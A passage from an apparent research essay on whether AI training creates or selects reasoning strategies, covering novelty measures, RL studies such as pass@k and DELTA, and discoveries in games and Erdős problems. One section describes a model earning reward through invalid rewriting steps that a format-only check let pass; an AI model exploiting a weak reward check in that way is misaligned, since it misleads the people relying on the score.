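| Transfer | Uses a known strategy in a new field | Searching for good solutions by imitating the slow cooling of metal |
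| Composition | Joins several known strategies | Finding short matches in a transcript, then aligning the text between them |
| Abstraction | Forms a new concept or component that shortens later work | Arriving at the idea of number by comparing the lengths of lists |
| Method change | Changes how it finds strategies | Comparing the average score of the last five versions with that of the five before |

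A strategy's grade depends on the reference set it is compared with. For example, comparing averages was a method change for the hyperagent that wrote a tool to do it, but statisticians have used averages to reduce noise for more than a century. The grades also don't rank strategies by value, since a good composition can be worth far more than a trivial abstraction. Boden's combinational creativity covers transfer and composition, while abstraction and method change may or may not transform a field.

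Some evidence suggests that models are worse at abstraction than at transfer. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) tested associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things. Its current version covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra. A blend requires an abstraction that both things share. For example, one model blended Adam Smith with bacteria through the idea of agents whose local signals create order without central control. On average, models scored 10 to 16 percentage points lower on blends than on the other two tasks, and even leading models struggled to find the shared abstraction. The 75 people who did the same tasks also found blends hardest, and they scored below nearly every model.

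### Three historical cases

In place-value notation, the value of a digit depends on its position. The number 3,888 takes four digits, while the Roman numeral MMMDCCCLXXXVIII takes fifteen letters. Multiplying two four-digit numbers needs only 16 products from a small memorised table, plus some additions. The notation has the effect of an abstraction, but it may have begun as a transfer from the counting board, whose columns already stood for units, tens and hundreds. Writing those columns down mainly required a mark for an empty one.

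Complex numbers came from a formula for cubic equations that sometimes produced square roots of negative numbers, which no known number could equal. For x³ = 15x + 4, the formula gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

In 1572 Rafael Bombelli applied the usual rules of arithmetic anyway and found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. They add up to 4, which does solve the equation. Every operation was familiar, so a contemporary could have called this a composition. In Boden's terms, Bombelli had dropped a constraint on what counts as a number. Complex numbers later shortened work in trigonometry and electrical engineering, which makes them an abstraction. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton rebuilt them as pairs of ordinary numbers with a special rule for multiplication. This showed that they were a combination of known parts, but it hardly makes Bombelli's step less new.

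Breadth-first search finds the shortest way through a maze by visiting every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on. It is a composition because it combines a queue of places to visit with a record of places already seen. It is also an abstraction because programmers now use it as one component of larger algorithms. If a system that used to follow one idea at a time begins to search its candidate strategies breadth-first, it has made a method change. Whether the algorithm counts as new also depends on the reference set. Konrad Zuse described it in 1945, in a thesis that remained unpublished until 1972, so when Edward Moore devised it again in 1959, it was new to him but had been invented before.

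The verdicts are unclear because selection, transfer and composition describe how a strategy came about, while abstraction and method change describe its later effects. A strategy can therefore have different grades for its origin and its effect, and the grade for effect can rise centuries later, as it did for complex numbers.

### Measuring novelty in bits

Origin and effect can each have a number. For origin, let p be the probability that the earlier system would produce the strategy in one attempt. The strategy's surprisal is

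surprisal = log₂(1/p) bits,

so each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose a system nearly always sums the numbers from 1 to 100 term by term. To reach the pairing trick, it must look for a shortcut (1 attempt in 50), then consider both ends of the list (1 in 200 of those), then notice the equal sums and multiply (1 in 100 of those). The probability of all three is one in a million, and the surprisals add up to 5.64 + 7.64 + 6.64 ≈ 19.9, or about 20 bits. If training raises the probability to one in ten, the surprisal falls to 3.3 bits, and the difference of 16.6 bits measures how far training moved the system towards this strategy.

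Surprisal also determines how many attempts the earlier system would need, on average, to find the strategy by repeated sampling. A strategy with a surprisal of 20 bits would take about a million attempts. One at 60 bits would take about 10^18, so in practice the earlier system would never have found it, even though its probability was above zero.

For effect, choose a set of other problems and calculate

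net saving = length of solutions without the strategy − length with it − length of the strategy's description.

Summing 100 numbers term by term takes 99 lines of working, and pairing them takes three. If pairing takes ten lines to describe, it saves 20 × 96 − 10 = 1,910 lines over 20 other sums of this kind. Over 20 geometry problems it shortens nothing, so the description adds ten lines. Because the saving depends on the problems chosen, researchers should choose them before they know which strategy they are testing.

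Surprisal alone can't measure novelty, because random noise also has high surprisal. A particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, but it doesn't help to solve anything. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies a program's novelty by its quality, so a program that fails its tests scores zero however unusual it is. The paper reports that larger models were more often correct but departed less from the baseline solutions. Even a correct program can contain noise, though. For example, a sorting program that first calculates 500 digits of π and then ignores them is both correct and unusual. The unused calculation shows up in the net saving because it makes every solution longer.

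A strategy's surprisal also falls as the system learns it. Albalak and colleagues call a related problem the creative paradox: rewarding a model for a creative response makes that response more common and so less novel. They instead trained a second model to write a short hint for each prompt, and left the responding model unchanged. An average of 22.8 out of 64 responses per prompt were novel, good and distinct from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the responding model directly. This is an attempt at method change, but the study concerned the variety of responses and did not test whether the hints led to better reasoning strategies.

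### When two solutions use the same strategy

Language models produce texts, and many different texts can express the same strategy. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, that exact text has a surprisal of 200 bits even if it uses the most ordinary method. To find the surprisal of a strategy, researchers must add up the probabilities of all the texts that use it, so they need a way to identify those texts.

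Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, try to separate the strategy behind a solution from its wording and layout. They add a variable to a model and train it to select the strategy. Changing the variable should change the procedure used on a given problem, and each value should stand for the same procedure across related problems. The training focuses on the tokens that are hardest for the original model to predict, since those tend to be where the choice of method is made.

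On controlled tasks such as adding lists, sorting and finding paths through grids, Altabaa and Lafferty found that the variable came to match the known strategies. They could check this because they had a list of reference strategies for each task. A new strategy would not be on such a list, and a classifier might label it as the most similar known one.

Comparing how solutions behave avoids the need for a list. At a chosen level of detail, two solutions use the same strategy if they compute the same intermediate results, need effort that grows the same way with problem size, and fail on the same problems. The level of detail can change whether two solutions count as the same. Hayes's ways of getting 5,050 all take a few operations however long the series is, so they are one strategy if we compare only effort, but their intermediate results differ. For the numbers from 1 to 99, pairing leaves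 50 without a partner, while multiplying the average by the count needs no special step.

Merging variants also lowers the surprisal. If three variants each have a probability of one in a million, the merged strategy has a probability of three in a million, or 18.3 bits. Sampling can't directly establish values much higher than this. If a million attempts by the earlier system contain no example of a strategy, researchers can be about 95% confident that its probability is below three in a million. Its surprisal would then be above 18.3 bits, but they can't tell from these attempts whether it is 20 bits or 60.

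### Tests that would bear on novelty

One strong test would be to train a model only on text from before a known discovery and count how often it makes the discovery. A model trained on text up to 1904, for instance, could not have read about special relativity. But later knowledge can leak in through modern introductions to old books, and the wording of a question can reveal part of the answer. Zahavy's concession about general relativity is relevant because a model given Einstein's assumptions skips the step Zahavy considers hardest. Failure would also be ambiguous, because much less text survives from before 1905 than developers use to train current models, and the model might simply be too weak.

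In synthetic worlds, researchers invent the rules and can audit everything the model has seen, so they can avoid leaks of known strategies from the training data. But results there may not carry over to mathematics or science.

A single precedent can refute a claim of historical novelty, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim. A search in 1960, for example, would probably have missed Zuse's thesis. The search should also cover the output of other models. When Schapiro and colleagues compared 35 models, one in five of the concepts a model invented for an item shared two or more invented properties with another model's concept.

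*The Refutability Gap* (2026) identifies further obstacles. Outsiders often can't search a model's training data, and reports of discoveries leave out failed attempts and the transcripts that would show how much people helped. The surprisal of a discovery is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the model tried, because even a very improbable strategy is likely to turn up after enough attempts.

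When other people use a strategy, they test it on problems that its inventor did not choose. This testing can take decades among humans, and early rejection is a poor guide to a strategy's value. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. Testing can be much faster with AI systems. Within days, researchers can give the strategy to several unrelated models, withhold it from identical copies of those models, and measure the net saving on new problems.

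## Whether reinforcement learning creates strategies or selects them

Reinforcement learning offers a good test of novelty, because researchers can sample the same model before and after training and estimate how rare a strategy was beforehand. Many of them think this training only selects among things the base model could already do. The selection thesis is that if a trained model solves a problem, the base model could already solve it within K attempts, and training only raised the probability of success. K has to be small enough to be practical, because a language model gives every text some probability and would solve any problem with unlimited attempts. The opposing view is that training builds strategies the base model would never produce in practice.

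The usual training algorithm makes the selection thesis plausible from the start. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. If r is an attempt's reward, 1 or 0, training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt in proportion to

A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation).

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets A = 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can therefore act directly only on solutions the model already sometimes finds.

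### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that reinforcement learning selects strategies rather than creating them. It compares base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

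The curves can cross because training makes common successes more reliable while some rare ones disappear. Song and colleagues also found this when models trained on their own filtered answers. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training adds no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model sets the limit. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, and the student beat its base model at every number of attempts. This control shows that pass@k can detect an expansion when there is one. The strategies were new to the student, though its teacher already had them.

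Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They found 29 school word problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. But its average success rate on them was already 23.5%, so the check shows what training did for problems of moderate difficulty and could not have revealed a strategy that the base model lacked.

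Part of the gain in such experiments comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In Du and colleagues' main experiment, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. A longer run improved reasoning more, raising the share correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Scores near 30% had a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so this gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

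Worked examples in the prompt can also produce much of the gain that training does. On the school problems, they raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, while the trained model scored 76.0% without examples. On harder competition problems, they raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 61.4%. Eliciting abilities the base model already has therefore explains nearly all of the gain on the school problems and part of the gain on the competition problems.

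### What pass@k leaves open

Guessing is one of several weak points in the inference from pass@k to selection. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition often used in these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting any given problem right within 256 attempts, and a 64% chance within 1,024. Guessing probably also favours base models, because their answers vary more.

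Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On the school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, it had one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess hardly ever passes all the tests. So guessing may exaggerate the crossing on AIME but doesn't fully explain it.

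A harder problem is that pass@k counts correct answers, and two models can reach the same answer by different strategies. To compare the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well the base model predicts the trained model's solutions, token by token. The base model predicted them about as well as it predicted the more typical of its own solutions. But they tested only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it can easily miss a single new idea. If a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, that step raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

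The choice of K also determines whether a rare strategy counts as one the base model already had. Yue and colleagues point out that their base models succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which is a fair defence for the problems they tested. The more interesting cases are those where the base model fails at every K researchers can feasibly test.

### A few different decisions

If reinforcement learning only made the base model's most likely solutions more likely, it would be unnecessary, because developers could do that without training. They could, for example, raise the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power and rescale, which would turn probabilities of 60% and 40% into about 84% and 16%. This sharpening favours the solutions that were already most likely, right or wrong, whereas reinforcement learning favours those that earn the reward.

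Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training on an easier benchmark, depending on the model, but brought no consistent gain on AIME. They then had the base model write the solution but use the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was only about 4% of tokens. The table gives the results for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on 120 AIME problems.

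| How the solution was written | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, using its own first choice where the models differ | 14.7 |
| Base model with the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered about a third of the gain from training. This is clearly elicitation, since one word can't contain a strategy. The later choices contributed more, but they had to be the right choices at the right moments. A rule that inserted the words the trained model most often uses for pausing made the base model worse.

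At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the trained model 61.4%, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model might be. Zhang and colleagues state that this does not establish that training creates solutions the base model could not reach. The base model may well assign a good probability to the trained model's choice even where it ranks another token higher.

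Such choices can still combine into a very rare solution. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. It then gets all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts, so researchers who gave it 1,000 attempts would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. If training raises each probability to 95%, the solution appears in about 60% of attempts. Training has then produced a solution that is new for practical purposes, only by selecting decisions the base model already made some of the time.

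### Puzzles that the base model could not solve

The argument that reinforcement learning creates strategies began with ProRL (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025), which continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. The trained models could solve some kinds of problem, such as puzzles about letters drawn on a grid, on which their base models did poorly even with many attempts. Because the training data mixed many kinds of task, it is hard to tell what the models learned from which problems.

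*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cleaner test called DELTA, whose problems come from templates that the researchers control. One group of problems is based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. One component removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories so that no model could have seen solutions written in it.

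In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept every tape that contained a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After 12,800 failures, we can be about 95% confident that its average success rate was below 0.023%. Ordinary training with a reward of 1 or 0 also failed, because the model almost never produced a success to learn from.

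Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages:

1. They first gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a factory sorted correctly. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with under 1% of factories fully correct.
2. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct factories. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

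After training, the model solved all the test puzzles. Rare successes could help explain how it improved after the long flat stretch. With 768 attempts per step, the model made about 350,000 attempts in 450 steps, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given it about 35 successes to learn from. A test with 128 attempts per puzzle is a much smaller search than the training run.

The result is good evidence against the selection thesis for any practical K, but the model had help from the researchers, who gave it partial credit as it got closer to a solution. Training on a series of easier puzzles also worked, provided that they required some of the same skills. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles led to success, but practice on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty did not. On a harder family of puzzles, even partial credit never produced a fully correct factory.

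The winning strategy was also probably not new in a strong sense. Sun and colleagues compare these factories to finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. Using one to find a pattern is a textbook technique, and the model's training data very probably described it. The model lacked a way to carry out the technique with two unusual components in an unfamiliar language.

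DELTA also tested how far learned skills extend by having the model write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. After training on each feature separately, the model wrote correct programs for several unseen combinations of features 60% to 70% of the time, up from nearly zero. It almost always failed when special starting conditions made a ball repeat the same path forever. Sun and colleagues think such cases require a qualitatively new idea. But an accurate simulator should handle a repeating path like any other, so some of the failures may come from fragile programs rather than the lack of a new idea.

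### Training in a world of known rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on data they had generated, so they could be sure of what it had seen. The data were strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, if a rule expands b into dff, the model can also contract dff back into b. Before reinforcement learning, the model saw only long chains of single steps, each applying one rule in either direction.

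During reinforcement learning, the model then received a string and was rewarded for reducing it to the correct single letter. Each solution could have at most 256 tokens. A solution that applied one rule per step fitted within this limit at the first difficulty level, but was one step too long at the second, two at the third, and so on up to four at the fifth. The model could solve the problems above the first level only by finding a shorter solution.

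With 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level, the base model solved 62.5% at the first level, 18.8% at the second, 6.3% at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After training, the model could solve problems at the fourth and fifth levels within 16 attempts, though its training had included only the first three.

Because the rules were known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step the model wrote. They found two kinds of valid shortcut:

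- A sequential shortcut merges steps that depend on each other. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can rewrite bae directly as a.
- A parallel shortcut carries out independent steps at once, such as rewriting dffae as bc.

The shortcuts appeared in phases. At first, the model mostly became better at applying single rules. Sequential shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. Parallel shortcuts became common later. By the end, most of the model's sequential shortcuts were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints.

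The researchers compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them in full. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then plateaued, especially on the hard problems. The resulting model also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Because the reward checked only the format and the final letter, a solution with an invalid step could still succeed, and the model was then trained to imitate that step too.

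GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step occurs in k₁ of the successes and k₀ of the failures. Ignoring technical details, the pressure on that step is proportional to

k₁/n − k₀/(G − n),

which is the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut occurs in 1 success and 9 failures, the difference is 25% − 75% = −50%, so training makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the one success. Its plateau was therefore a limit of the update rule, since the same model went further with another rule and the same reward.

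Whether the model learned shortcuts also depended on what the base model had learned. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions followed one another in the original data. When such chains were rare, the model never reliably learned shortcuts. In a control experiment, contractions were as common overall as in a successful version but came in shorter runs, and the model again learned few shortcuts. Besides learning the individual rules, the model needed practice in applying several in a row.

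The study is unclear about whether the model saw the target letter. According to the main text, it saw only the starting string, but the appendix says it saw the target too. A model that knew the target could have earned the reward by jumping straight to it with an invalid step. This is less of a worry because the check of individual steps showed that invalid steps stayed rare in the model trained with GRPO.

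The letters are arbitrary, so the model could have memorised a list of shortcuts. A second experiment, with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, makes this less likely. The model had to simplify logical circuits, and again the easy route was often too long. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the longer problems even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that nobody had shown it or required it to use, replacing "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" with X. The part in brackets is always false, so the model had extended the idea of removing a part whose value never changes.

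### Choosing a strategy and then improving it

Training does not always lead to new combinations. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model two ways to do arithmetic with remainders after division by 11. Suppose multiplying an unknown number by 3 and adding 5 leaves a remainder of 4. Working backwards, the model subtracts 5 to get 10 and then divides by 3 to get 7, since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 10. Working forwards, it writes 3x + 5 = 4 and solves the equation. Backward reasoning suits problems like this, while forward reasoning suits problems that give the starting number and ask for the result.

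Some models learned only one of the two strategies, forward and backward reasoning, from worked examples, and others learned both but chose between them at random. Both groups then went through reinforcement learning on longer problems. With both strategies available, the second group learned within about 40 steps to match the strategy to the problem, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The models that had learned only forward reasoning did not develop backward reasoning, and their accuracy on problems that called for it stayed at about 11%.

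The models also became better at carrying out a strategy they already had. Those that could only reason backward improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on long problems suited to that strategy. This took longer than learning which strategy to choose, and it happened only when the training problems were harder than the original examples. This kind of improvement is neither creating nor selecting a strategy, because the model uses the same strategy with fewer mistakes.

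In another experiment, the model had to solve several small problems in a row, passing each answer to the next. If the original examples included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If the examples included no chains, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills.

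The conflict may be due to what the models had practised before. The rewriting model failed to form shortcuts when its original data contained few chains, much like the arithmetic model that had never seen two problems joined together. Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which could have learned to combine steps from other material. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also penalized the model for moving far from its starting point and trained it for at most 1,000 steps, so their failures are weak evidence about what longer, less constrained training could do.

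### How much composition explains

The table shows that these results fall on different parts of the graded scale of novelty. In each case, novelty is relative to what the model could do before reinforcement learning.

| Result | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 29 word problems (Du and colleagues) | Selection | The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts |
| Forward and backward arithmetic (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) | Selection | Both strategies were in the examples, and the model learned when to use each |
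| Borrowed tokens on AIME (Zhang and colleagues) | Selection, perhaps composition | Single choices may be common in the base model while the full series is rare |
| Sorting coloured tape (Sun and colleagues) | Transfer and composition | A known kind of machine, built from unfamiliar components |
| Combined bouncing-ball features (Sun and colleagues) | Composition | The model had learned each feature separately |
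| Rewriting shortcuts (Abdulsalam and colleagues) | Composition in origin, abstraction in effect | Each shortcut joins known rules and then shortens later solutions |

Composition explains every case in which training took a model clearly beyond its base model, but it doesn't explain all the gains. Others came from better formatting, choosing the right strategy or making fewer mistakes. Composition also doesn't explain why a model finds one combination and misses another. In these experiments, that depended on whether the model had practised joining steps and whether it received some reward before reaching a full solution.

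Easier problems can provide that reward. Suppose a rewriting model uses a valid shortcut 5% of the time when one would help. It then solves a problem that requires one shortcut about once in 20 attempts, and a problem that requires four about once in 160,000. If training on the easier problems raises the rate to 80%, the model solves the harder problem in 41% of attempts. Training has only selected a shortcut that the model already used occasionally, but the result is a solution that the base model would almost never have found. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, one about the individual shortcuts and the other about the complete solution.

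None of these studies shows that training gives a model a new way to search for strategies. The closest example is the arithmetic model that stopped choosing at random, but it learned only to choose better between two strategies that people had taught it. The experiments were not designed to produce more, since they rewarded correct answers to one narrow kind of problem.

### Larger models and longer training

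Nearly all of these models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems. Selection could matter more or less in larger models. A larger base model already has more strategies, so selection could account for a larger share of the gains. But it also has more parts to combine and solves more hard problems at least occasionally, which gives training more successes to build on. The curves that Yue and colleagues measured still crossed at 32 billion parameters, so the effect isn't confined to the smallest models, but the range is too narrow to extrapolate reliably to frontier systems.

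The length of training makes a clearer difference. The tape puzzles seemed unsolvable for about 450 steps, and the rewriting shortcuts took thousands of rounds to become common. Anyone who stopped either experiment early would have reported that training created no new strategies. Du and colleagues' model also seemed to plateau after its first run, but the cause was a schedule that kept lowering the learning rate, which scales the changes to the model's weights. With a constant learning rate, the model started to improve again.

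But longer training does not always help. In Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@256 kept falling as training continued, and making 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 only slightly reduced the decline. They left open whether much larger runs would eventually overtake the base model. This remains unclear from the long runs by Khatri and colleagues, who tracked the average share of successful attempts, which can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. Outsiders usually can't repeat the comparison on frontier systems, because developers rarely release their base models.

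## Evidence of novelty in games, algorithms and mathematics

Outsiders who cannot sample a frontier system's base model can still compare what the system finds with what people already knew. Board games, algorithms and mathematics suit this comparison best, because experts in these fields keep good records and can usually tell whether a result is correct.

### Board games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players knew the shoulder hit well but rarely made it that far from the edge, and one commentator first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

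The board had about 325 empty points, so a player choosing at random would have made the move far more often than an expert. The hard part was recognising that it was good, which AlphaGo did by searching ahead.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that people lacked but could learn from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that led it to choose a sequence of moves. They kept a pattern only if a second network could learn it from examples and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

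Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the smallest gain was one puzzle. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The study had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. On the other hand, the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

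In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The advanced pawn weakens the black king, which allows a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Schut and colleagues point out that players already knew how to provoke pawns this way. The queen sacrifice, planned for long-term advantage, may be new. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural". Their judgment is useful evidence because few people know existing chess ideas better.

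### Searches that people set up

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic scorer to select among them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method uses 7 multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices, so applying it twice to multiply 4 × 4 matrices takes 49. Like Strassen's, the new method works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be nested to multiply larger ones. This lowers the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to about 2.792, still far above the laser method's. In 1970, Abraham Waksman published a method that needs only 46 multiplications, but it can't be nested because it assumes that ab = ba, which doesn't generally hold for matrices.

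People designed much of the search. Mathematicians had long known that the problem amounts to breaking a three-dimensional table of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible, where each piece corresponds to one multiplication. The DeepMind team also supplied the scorer and a working program that looked for such pieces by gradual adjustment. AlphaEvolve rewrote parts of that program, and the rewritten program found the 48 pieces. So there were two discoveries, an improved search procedure and the formula it found. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic produced a version of the formula that doesn't need complex numbers.

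DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published later in 2025, searched for a reinforcement learning rule, the formula that updates an agent after each experience. It represents the rule as a neural network and adjusts the network so that agents trained with it earn more reward. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the human-designed rules on those games and on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search.

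The researchers decided in advance that the rule would give the agent targets for its outputs. They defined some outputs in the usual way, such as the expected reward of each action, and left others without a set meaning. These came to carry information about upcoming rewards. The rule also used later predictions to correct earlier ones, an old technique in the field that nobody had told the system to use. The search could find new things to predict and new ways to use the predictions, but it could not find a rule that worked without targets.

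### A familiar formula in Erdős problem 1196

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which have become an informal benchmark for AI through a website run by Thomas Bloom. Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Each member a contributes 1/(a log a) to the set's Erdős sum. The 1966 conjecture was that if all the members are large, the sum can hardly exceed 1. The best proven limit was about 1.399.

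In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and received a proof. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, reworked it around a random walk. The walk relies on a standard formula from the study of prime numbers,

sum of Λ(q) over all divisors q of n = log n,

where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. The argument has four steps:

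1. From a number n, the walk moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12 it moves to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%. The formula guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set.
3. The chances of visiting the various members therefore add up to at most 1.
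4. With suitable starting points, the chance of visiting a large number a is about 1/(a log a), so the Erdős sum is at most slightly above 1.

Much of the earlier work had implicitly used a walk with no randomness, which always removes the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. Lichtman, a co-author who had proved the limit of 1.399, had also found that a related statement tied to this older rule fails by a factor of about 1.78. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* quotes another co-author, Terence Tao, as saying that people had collectively made "a slight wrong turn at move one". The formula was well known in related areas, but nobody had applied it to this kind of question.

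Alexeev and colleagues have since used the method to settle a second conjecture from 1966 and a revised version of one by Banks and Martin, and to shorten the proof of Erdős's main conjecture about primitive sets. Przemek Chojecki, working with GPT-5.4, applied similar methods to another Erdős problem. Autonomous runs of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs of both 1966 conjectures, while people and models shared the work on the others. According to Lichtman, the writing in the model's original proof was "quite poor", and it took an expert to extract the idea. Tao thinks it is too early to judge the method's long-term significance.

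### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, where some distances occur in many directions. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by that factor turns these into unit distances. Some larger numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways, but the number of ways grows slowly. The number of pairs therefore grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above a fixed number greater than 1 as n increases.

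In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10^−38.

The construction first treats each grid point as a number a + b√−1. Larger number systems, called number fields, have their own whole numbers, which form grids in more dimensions. The proof uses a sequence of fields whose grids have more and more dimensions, takes the points in a bounded region of each grid, and projects them onto the plane. It selects steps that have length 1 in every coordinate, so they still have length 1 after projection.

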